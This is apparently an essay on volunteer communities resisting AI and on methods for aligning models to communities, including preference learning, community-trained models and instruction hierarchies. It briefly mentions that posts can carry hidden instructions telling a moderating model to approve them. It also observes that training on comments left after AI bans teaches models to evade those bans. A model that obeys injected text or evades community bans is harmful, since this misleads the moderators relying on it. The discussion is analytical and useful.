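An earlier blackout, in 2015, was more successful. Moderators closed subreddits after Reddit dismissed an employee who helped run its celebrity interviews, and the chief executive soon resigned. Reddit lost much less by replacing a chief executive than it would have lost by giving up its plan to charge for data. Because the 2023 blackout had a 48-hour limit, Reddit also knew how long it would have to wait for many of the subreddits to reopen.

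Moderators would find it hard to repeat the protest. They had made public subreddits private using a setting that Reddit supplied, and since September 2024 they have needed Reddit's approval to do so.

The 2023 exemption for moderation tools is now in doubt too. In August 2026 Reddit promised to "continue to support limited public API access", but on 30 September it announced that public access would end in March 2027, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Developers must move their programs to Reddit's platform or sign an agreement with the company. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move. Reddit is offering $1,000 for each eligible app that moves, but Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, puts the fund at $1 million, enough for 1,000 apps.

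Reddit also set 13 November as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in other software, and blamed AI scraping for the decision. Moderators can get alerts through a replacement app, but other users of the feeds have no replacement.

### How the disputes turned out

| What volunteers refused | Who controlled the decision | Pressure they could apply | What they won | Latest position |
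|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order that stopped moderators enforcing AI bans, Stack Exchange, 2023 | Company | Unmoderated posts, press coverage | New evidence rules and a review period | Stack Overflow's ban still in its 2026 policy |
| End of the free data dump, Stack Exchange, 2023 | Company | Same strike | Company resumed the dump | Login and declaration required since July 2024 |
| Charges for data access, Reddit, 2023 | Company | Closed subreddits, press coverage | Exemptions for some apps and tools | Public access due to end in March 2027 |
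| AI-written stories, Archive of Our Own, 2023 | Charity | Threats to remove stories | Apology for a lawyer's remarks, but no ban | Archive kept accepting them |
| Sale of answers to OpenAI, Stack Overflow, 2024 | Company | Deleted answers | Nothing | Sale went ahead and moderators restored answers |
| Dataset of fan fiction, 2025 | Uploader and Hugging Face | Takedown notices | Hugging Face disabled its copy | Old copies of stories still circulating in autumn 2026 |
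| AI summaries, Wikipedia, 2025 | Charity | Objections, press coverage | Pause before the test began | No summaries among the features listed for 2026–27 |
| AI-written articles, English Wikipedia, 2026 | Editors | Control of the text | Ban | In force in October 2026 |
| Mostly AI-generated software, Codeberg, 2026 | Members of the host | Binding vote | Ban | Adopted in July 2026 |

Bans that volunteers apply in their daily work have lasted best. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that English Wikipedia's ban was still in force seven months after editors adopted it. The pause on AI summaries is less secure, because the Wikimedia Foundation promised only to involve editors if it tries summaries again. Reddit and Stack Exchange have since narrowed the concessions they made on data access.

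The comparison is rough. The recent bans have had only a few months to fail, while the 2023 concessions have had three years.

### What gives volunteers leverage

A work stoppage puts pressure on a host when work arrives constantly and nobody else can do it. During the 2023 strike, reported posts piled up on Stack Overflow, and the company could not quickly hire people who knew enough programming to take over.

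That leverage has shrunk with the site. Programmers asked 1,304 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). That is a fall from about 6,700 a day to 42. A few employees could read 42 questions a day, though moderators also deal with answers, comments and spam.

The company also depends less on new questions than it used to, because it can sell access to the old answers. One of its executives argued in October 2026 that people who predict its death confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of the knowledge itself, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Strikers who refuse to write new answers can't take back the millions already there. They would have more leverage over the company's future, because programming languages change and buyers will eventually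 want answers about new versions.

Many experienced contributors are leaving without making any demands. Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputation were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). As with Hirschman's railway, the people who leave are the ones whose complaints the company would have taken most seriously, and managers can't learn from their departure alone what would bring them back.

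Bad publicity works best against a host that depends on people who care how it treats volunteers. Readers who donate to Wikipedia may well care, and the Foundation paused its summaries within days. Reddit also received much bad publicity in 2023, but it depends mainly on advertisers, who want an audience. Its advertising revenue grew by 54% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Fischer.

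Volunteers who control the rules can refuse AI without winning a dispute with the host. Wikipedia's editors have this control, as do Reddit's moderators on many subjects. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit about software whose code anyone may reuse, banned AI projects. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, objects that the new rules also keep out people who maintain a project alone and people who don't speak English. Members who dislike the rules can't vote on them, so a ban can last on a company's site even if most of the community has no binding say in it.

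Moderators also depend on Reddit for the tools to enforce their rules. Many use Automod, which removes or holds back posts that meet conditions the moderators have written. Under the changes that Constantin describes, subreddits that are new or have never used Automod can't use it to remove, filter or approve posts. Reddit's own enforcement tools become the default, and in August the company replaced parts of Automod with AI. Moderators can still write a rule against AI-written posts but may have to rely on Reddit's AI to enforce it.

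### Why few people left for Codidact

A host has more reason to listen if its volunteers could move to another site. After Stack Exchange removed Monica Cellio as a moderator in 2019, some contributors started building Codidact, a similar question-and-answer site run by a non-profit. Codidact lets contributors keep full rights over their work and asks them to help decide how the site develops. Some people used both sites for years and left Stack Exchange only after the 2023 strike. They put "moved to Codidact" in their old usernames to advertise the alternative.

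Wu and colleagues found several reasons why others stayed on Stack Exchange. Codidact's volunteer developers had jobs and lived in different time zones, so work went slowly, and one interviewee found the interface outdated. The main difficulty was Codidact's small size. One contributor liked Codidact but valued Stack Exchange as the only large place where people wrote carefully curated answers. People with questions and experts who can answer them each go where the other group already is, so even if everyone preferred Codidact, anyone who moved early would find few people there.

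The licence on Stack Exchange's old answers allowed Codidact to copy them, but Codidact decided against copying them on a large scale because it had too few volunteers. So people searching for an old answer still ended up on Stack Exchange. One interviewee concluded that communities fragment rather than migrate.

Volunteers can sometimes move their work to a new host. In 2012 most of the administrators of Wikitravel, a company-owned travel guide, left for Wikivoyage. They took the text with them, and the Wikimedia Foundation provided the servers. The company sued two volunteers but didn't stop the move. Wikitravel was far smaller than Stack Overflow, which made the move easier, but having an established host and the existing text also helped.

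Stack Exchange's contributors have at least kept the option of taking their answers elsewhere. They share copies of the data dump as torrents, which let everyone who has a file send pieces of it to others. A company that deletes a file from its own server can't easily remove copies from hundreds of home computers. One commenter urged people to set up machines that share the files permanently, so that the dumps could not "disappear quietly".

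Reddit doesn't publish such a dump. Wu and colleagues suggest that members of such communities could donate copies of their own posts to a shared archive. They also advise communities to make regular backups and set up places to talk outside the host's control before a dispute begins. They write in a later summary that platforms are more likely to listen when communities can leave without losing their data. But an archive preserves only what people have already written, and a new site also needs people willing to answer new questions.

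### Why refusing reuse for AI is hardest

The copies that protect contributors against Stack Exchange also make it harder to keep their answers out of AI training, because an AI developer can download the same torrent as a librarian.

Many sites try to discourage copying with robots.txt, a public file that lists which automated programs should stay away from which pages. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips those pages. But the server still sends them to any program that requests them, so compliance is voluntary. The engineers who standardised the file in 2022 wrote that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

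Codidact uses robots.txt, but one of Wu and colleagues' interviewees said it stopped only crawlers from ethical companies. The researchers add that a growing number of crawlers ignore such files. They didn't measure how many, but robots.txt is weak whatever the number, because compliance is voluntary.

Refusing reuse also has to work every time, because once one crawler copies an archive and publishes it, everyone else can copy it from there. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, can delete a machine-written article a week after it gets past them. Suppose 20 developers want a site's text, and each independently has a 90% chance of respecting a request to stay away. The chance that all 20 respect it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

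Hugging Face disabled its copy of the fan fiction scraped in 2025, but another copy remained on a Russian website. A refusal can still protect stories that nobody has copied yet, which may matter a good deal to someone who is still writing.

Hosts can do more than contributors to prevent copying, because they can require a login. In October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become mainly a site for logged-in users, partly to stop scraping. It said most unauthorised copying happened in the logged-out part of the site. Reddit will test the change first outside the United States. People who follow a search engine link will still see the linked page.

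Reddit will also keep licensing posts to AI companies. It signed a deal with Google in 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and a similar one with OpenAI. Requiring a login may therefore keep members' posts from companies that haven't paid Reddit, but not from those that have. Members gain no say over who trains on their posts.

### Whether a charity makes the difference

Volunteers on Wikipedia have done better than those on Reddit, which suggests that refusal succeeds when a charity owns the site. Frey and Schneider cautiously suggest something similar about self-government, noting that non-profit organisations support both Wikipedia and Debian, a volunteer-made operating system. A charity has no shareholders who profit when it sells contributors' work. Its founders may also have chosen that legal form because they wanted contributors to run the project, in which case the form is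 partly a result of self-government.

Codeberg, a non-profit that stores code for free software projects as an alternative to Microsoft's GitHub, fits the claim well. In July 2026 its members voted to stop hosting software that is mostly AI-generated, as Sneddon (2026) reports in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*. The members didn't have to persuade a separate owner, so they had effective voice in Frey and Schneider's sense. But people who store code on Codeberg without being members had no vote.

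Other cases don't fit this pattern. Stack Exchange belongs to a company, but its moderators won back the power to enforce their bans. The Wikimedia Foundation is a charity, but in August 2014 it overruled German Wikipedia's editors, who had voted to turn off a new image viewer by default. When an administrator disabled the viewer, the Foundation restored it and locked the code so that no administrator could change it. The Foundation gave up that power in November 2015, after long protests.

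The host's need for volunteer work explains these cases better than who owns the site. Stack Exchange needed its moderators to remove bad answers, while the Foundation could run an image viewer without help from German editors. Charitable ownership still matters when a host has to choose between its volunteers and extra income, as Reddit did in 2023, but it matters less when the charity and the volunteers disagree about what the site is for.

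The charity that runs Archive of Our Own rejected a ban on AI-written stories because it wanted to preserve all kinds of fan work. Its volunteers would have had to enforce a ban, and the writers who demanded one had little leverage beyond removing their own stories. Unlike Stack Overflow's contributors, however, these writers can each donate ten dollars to become members of the charity and vote for board candidates who support a ban.

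## What it would mean to align an AI system to a community

Volunteers who object to an AI system usually have to persuade the host. A developer could instead try to align the system to the community, that is, to train it to behave as the community would like. The usual method is preference learning, which works well for choosing between answers but cannot record a preference for no AI answers at all.

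### How preference learning works

Training has three steps. First, people see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a program that scores outputs, so that the outputs people picked tend to get higher scores. Third, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score well.

The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the standard one, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If outputs a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), then

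probability of picking a over b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

When two outputs have equal scores, people pick each one half the time. If one output's score is higher, people pick it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. The software looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, because adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability. Suppose a reader finds two summaries of an article useful and would score them +6 and +5, while an editor thinks neither belongs on the page and would score them −5 and −6. Both would pick the first summary 73% of the time, so their choices would look the same in the data. The reward model can learn which summary is better, but not whether either is better than having no summary.

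A developer could partly fix this by adding "no summary" to the options people compare, just as raters can already prefer an answer in which a chatbot declines to help. But somebody has still installed that chatbot, and preference data can't settle whether to install one, because the host makes that decision outside the training. If editors chose "no summary" for every article, training might produce a model that rarely wrote anything, but the host could then replace it with a different model.

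### Ninety readers and ten editors

The way a developer combines people's wishes matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A site asks 100 people to rate a feature that summarises articles, where 0 means they don't care whether it exists. Ninety readers rate it +1 because it would save them a little time. Ten editors rate it −5 because they would have to check the summaries and deal with complaints about mistakes.

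| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | (90 × 1 − 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = +0.4 | Launch |
| Majority vote | 90 to 10 in favour | Launch |
| Each editor counts as two readers | (90 × 1 − 20 × 5) ÷ 110 = −0.09 | No launch |
| Weight by hours of work on articles | Only the editors count: −5 | No launch |
| Veto for those who maintain the articles | All ten object | No launch |

The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. Pang and colleagues speculate, based on their survey, that the people who participate most in online communities are more inclined to want strict rules or to reject AI altogether.

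Averaging assumes that one person's −5 means five times as much as another's +1, and it rewards exaggeration. If the editors had claimed −10, the average would have been −0.1. The result also depends on how many readers and editors the site asks. Wikipedia has about 5,500 readers for every editor, so if it polled everyone and the readers all said +1, the editors would have to rate the feature below −5,500 to stop it.

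Weighting by work changes the outcome as soon as an editor counts for more than 1.8 readers, but we can't work out from the ratings whether the right number is 1, 2 or 50. A veto has the opposite problem from a majority vote, because the editors could block the feature even if they rated it −0.1 and the readers rated it +5, for an average of almost +4.5. That would be hard to defend if the feature required nothing of the editors, and much easier if it depended on their unpaid checking. The choice of rule therefore depends on what entitles a group to decide, and a developer can't find that out by collecting more ratings.

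### What training does when people disagree

A developer who trains an AI system on people's choices between options has already chosen a rule for combining their preferences, perhaps without noticing. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when standard preference learning pools choices from people who disagree, it ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

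With two options, this is a majority vote. The summary feature would beat no feature by 90 to 10, even if the editors' rating were −500, because a comparison records which option a person picked, not how much they cared.

With three options, a compromise can win. Suppose 60 readers rank unchecked summaries first because those arrive sooner, checked summaries second, and no summaries third. Forty editors rank checked summaries first, no summaries second, and unchecked summaries third.

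- Unchecked summaries get 60% against checked ones and 60% against none, an average of 60%.
- Checked summaries get 40% against unchecked ones and 100% against none, an average of 70%.
- No summaries get 40% against unchecked ones and 0% against checked ones, an average of 20%.

Checked summaries win, although most people would rather have unchecked ones. That seems a good result, but the readers can overturn it by pretending to like checked summaries least. The average for checked summaries then falls to 40%, and unchecked summaries win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate outputs for AI developers can have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

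Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers also proved that no method using only comparisons can always identify the option that is best on average when strength of preference counts.

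They suggest estimating a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people disagree, and the developer can then judge each output by the bottom of its range. To test this, they mixed comparisons that people had made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, while the best version that used the bottom of the range did so for 13%. That version was only slightly less accurate at picking helpful answers, at 66% compared with 68%.

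On the invented site, judging the feature by its lowest ratings would give the ten editors something close to a veto, because those ratings are theirs. But any other small group with an extreme view would get the same power, and the researchers acknowledge that catering to such groups could be dangerous.

### Learning from what a community upvotes

A developer can keep each community's preferences separate instead of pooling them. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *ComPO* with comments from 187 subreddits. They treated one comment as preferred to another under the same post if it was posted later but got at least twice as many upvotes. They put the subreddit's name in front of each question and trained a small open model, Llama 2, on about 1.4 million such pairs.

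To test the result, they asked people which of two answers would get more upvotes in a particular subreddit. The judges chose the new model's answer 46.5% of the time and the answer of a model trained without subreddit names 37.1% of the time. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for history subreddits were mixed. The researchers could not recruit enough subreddit members, so they looked for people who resembled members. Of these judges, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and newcomers browsed it for five to ten minutes before judging.

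*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) presents a method that learns from what a community leaves up, so it doesn't need votes. Software converts each comment into a list of numbers, with similar comments getting similar numbers. Given a new question, the method finds similar past discussions and favours replies close to many of those that members accepted there. Gerard and Volkova applied it to communities where asking people to rate answers would be costly or unethical, such as support forums for eating disorders. Human judges and experts preferred the resulting answers to those from simpler methods.

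Both methods can pick up a community's tone and standards of evidence, but neither can capture its refusal of AI, and they may even undermine it. Kumar and colleagues' data includes r/AskHistorians, which bans AI-written answers. Gerard and Volkova tested their idea on votes from r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview, where the Zurich researchers had posted secretly. If moderators delete every comment that sounds like a machine, the remaining comments are good examples of how to sound human, and a model trained on them will be better at getting past the ban.

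The members of r/AskHistorians were voting on answers about history, not on whether a model should learn to write such answers. Gerard and Volkova themselves write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". Kumar and colleagues add that if a member later deletes a comment, there may be no way to make the model unlearn it.

An AI system shouldn't always fit in with a community. Mittal and colleagues found that some AI replies to people recovering from opioid addiction followed the community's norms in unhelpful ways, such as validating a distressed person too much.

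A developer also can't get the same effect just by telling a model which community it is in. *Handle with CARE* (2026) describes a test in which models simulated how 207 subreddits would react to 2,194 posts. Naming the community did not consistently make the reactions more realistic.

### Asking the community directly

Wikipedia's patrollers use AI tools that flag edits likely to be damaging. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lets editors create the test data for such tools. Over a week, 12 editors labelled 757 edits as damaging or not during their normal patrolling. Each editor could give a personal label, and they discussed disagreements to settle on a joint one. The system kept both, so readers can see where editors still disagreed.

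The researchers used the joint labels to compare an established tool, ORES, with the Wikimedia Foundation's planned replacement. They calculated how often each tool would rate a randomly chosen damaging edit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. ORES scored 0.84 and the replacement 0.79. The Foundation's developers had found that the replacement did better, but they had tested how well the tools predicted which edits people would later undo.

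People undo edits for many reasons. In one case an editor was removing vandalism, the vandal kept putting it back, and the tool replacing ORES flagged the editor. A dozen editors are too few to prove that ORES is better, but the case shows why a developer shouldn't assume that what happens on a site is what its members want. The same problem affects methods that learn from upvotes or from the comments a community leaves up.

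One editor the researchers interviewed wanted shared data so that editors could decide "whether we want this or not in our community". Wikibench gives them evidence for that decision, but the Foundation doesn't have to drop a tool that scores poorly.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with each other's short statements and software groups those who vote alike. The researchers used a training method from Anthropic in which a model judges outputs against written principles, so fewer people are needed to compare outputs.

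The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of people who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other, and kept the statements with the highest scores. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement that everyone in one group supported still needed about 72% support in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because a large group could not outvote a smaller one that the software had identified. But people who were too few to form a group, or whose allies were scattered across both, could still lose. In the invented example, the ten editors would have a veto if the software put them in their own group, and almost no influence if it didn't.

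The resulting model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. However, participants could only influence how the model behaved. Every principle had to fit the form "Choose the response that...", and the researchers removed statements that this kind of training can't implement, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Such training couldn't implement "Keep AI off this website" either. Huang and colleagues state that their method doesn't deal with public input into organisational or governance decisions.

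*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to letting people refuse. Over three days, 68 students in two university classes wrote rules on how they could use AI in their coursework. Some used a system in which they voted on specific cases and then wrote rules to fit, while others could only write and discuss rules. In one class, 74% of the rules proposed with the cases won majority support, compared with 23% of those proposed without them. In the other class, the figures were 73% and 37%.

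The difference arose partly because students who used cases proposed fewer rules. In the smaller class, eight of their 11 rules were popular, compared with seven of the other students' 19. The students who used cases also found it easier to understand why people disagreed. Students could vote to forbid a use of AI, but their instructors, who were two of the researchers, revised the rules before adopting them.

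*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025), a successor from some of the same researchers, applies this approach to AI bots. Members propose changes to their community's bot, see how it would respond in test situations, and decide together whether to deploy the changes. This lets them reject a change before it affects anyone. But it works only where the community controls the bot, so Wikipedia's editors could not use it to switch off a feature that the Foundation runs.

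Few companies seem interested in sharing this kind of control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but not meaningfully adopted them, and that they have no strong incentive to do so. Goldberg and colleagues observe that public consultations through tools such as Polis are too often one-off experiments. A host could give volunteers a veto without new technology. Stack Exchange, for example, tested its Answer Assistant only on sites whose moderators had agreed to it.

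### Giving a model the rules as a prompt

Moderators can also skip the training, paste their community's rules into a prompt and ask a model to apply them to each post. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain that this is attractive because someone can change how the model moderates just by editing a sentence. They argue that a prompt alone is still a poor way to govern a community.

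A model doesn't follow moderators' rules in a prompt as reliably as a program follows code, and someone can write a post with hidden instructions for the model to approve it. The company that made the model also gives it instructions, which take priority over the moderators' rules.

Neumann and colleagues also worry about the effect on the community. Human moderators come across unexpected cases, discuss them and improve the rules. English Wikipedia's editors, for example, narrowed their exception for copyediting within weeks of adopting it. If a model handles the cases, members lose that experience and may not notice that a rule needs changing. They may also start to word their rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that people can't get round it. And since a model can't take responsibility for a decision, members need a person they can appeal to. The researchers conclude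 that models should only assist human moderators.

This argument isn't based on an experiment, and it doesn't show that a model would make worse decisions than two tired volunteers with a thousand posts to read. A forum with so few moderators might sensibly let a model sort the queue. The moderators' loss of experience is a more lasting problem, because once they have stopped reading posts they will find it hard to judge whether the model is doing well.

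A prompt is also no use to a community that wants no AI. Its members could write "do not use AI here" in the rules, but the host would then give that rule to an AI to enforce.

### Whom a model is supposed to serve

AI developers train models to prioritize some people's instructions over others'. Neumann and colleagues describe an order in which the company that made the model comes first, then the business that deploys it, then the users. Someone lower in the order isn't supposed to be able to override someone higher up.

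The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 follows this order. Under it, Claude should act on behalf of Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and their users, and consider other people's interests without taking orders from them. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions similarly. Under both documents, the model should treat instructions in a web page or quoted text as information, not commands.

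Volunteers can occupy different places in this order. A moderator who sets up a bot for a subreddit is a deployer, and an editor who asks a chatbot to look for errors in an article is a user. But in most of the disputes, the volunteers were third parties. When the Wikimedia Foundation planned its summaries, it was the deployer, and the readers would have been the users. The editors had written the articles and would have had to moderate the summaries, but they had no authority to instruct the model.

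Reviewers are also third parties when someone asks a chatbot to write a Wikipedia article. The chatbot could reasonably write the text and mention that Wikipedia doesn't accept machine-written articles. If it refused, it would give Wikipedia's editors a say over text that the person might only want for a school project.

Developers have more reason to restrict an agent that can post the article itself. If the agent reads on a policy page that every bot needs approval, it can conclude that its user isn't entitled to authorise the edit, even if it treats the policy as information rather than an instruction. Similarly, a taxi driver shouldn't enter a private road just because the passenger asks. A developer could train agents to stop there, which would respect the editors' refusal without averaging it with the preferences of people who have never edited Wikipedia. The developer would still have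 to decide which sites' rules agents should follow, because an online shop could also post a notice forbidding agents to compare its prices.
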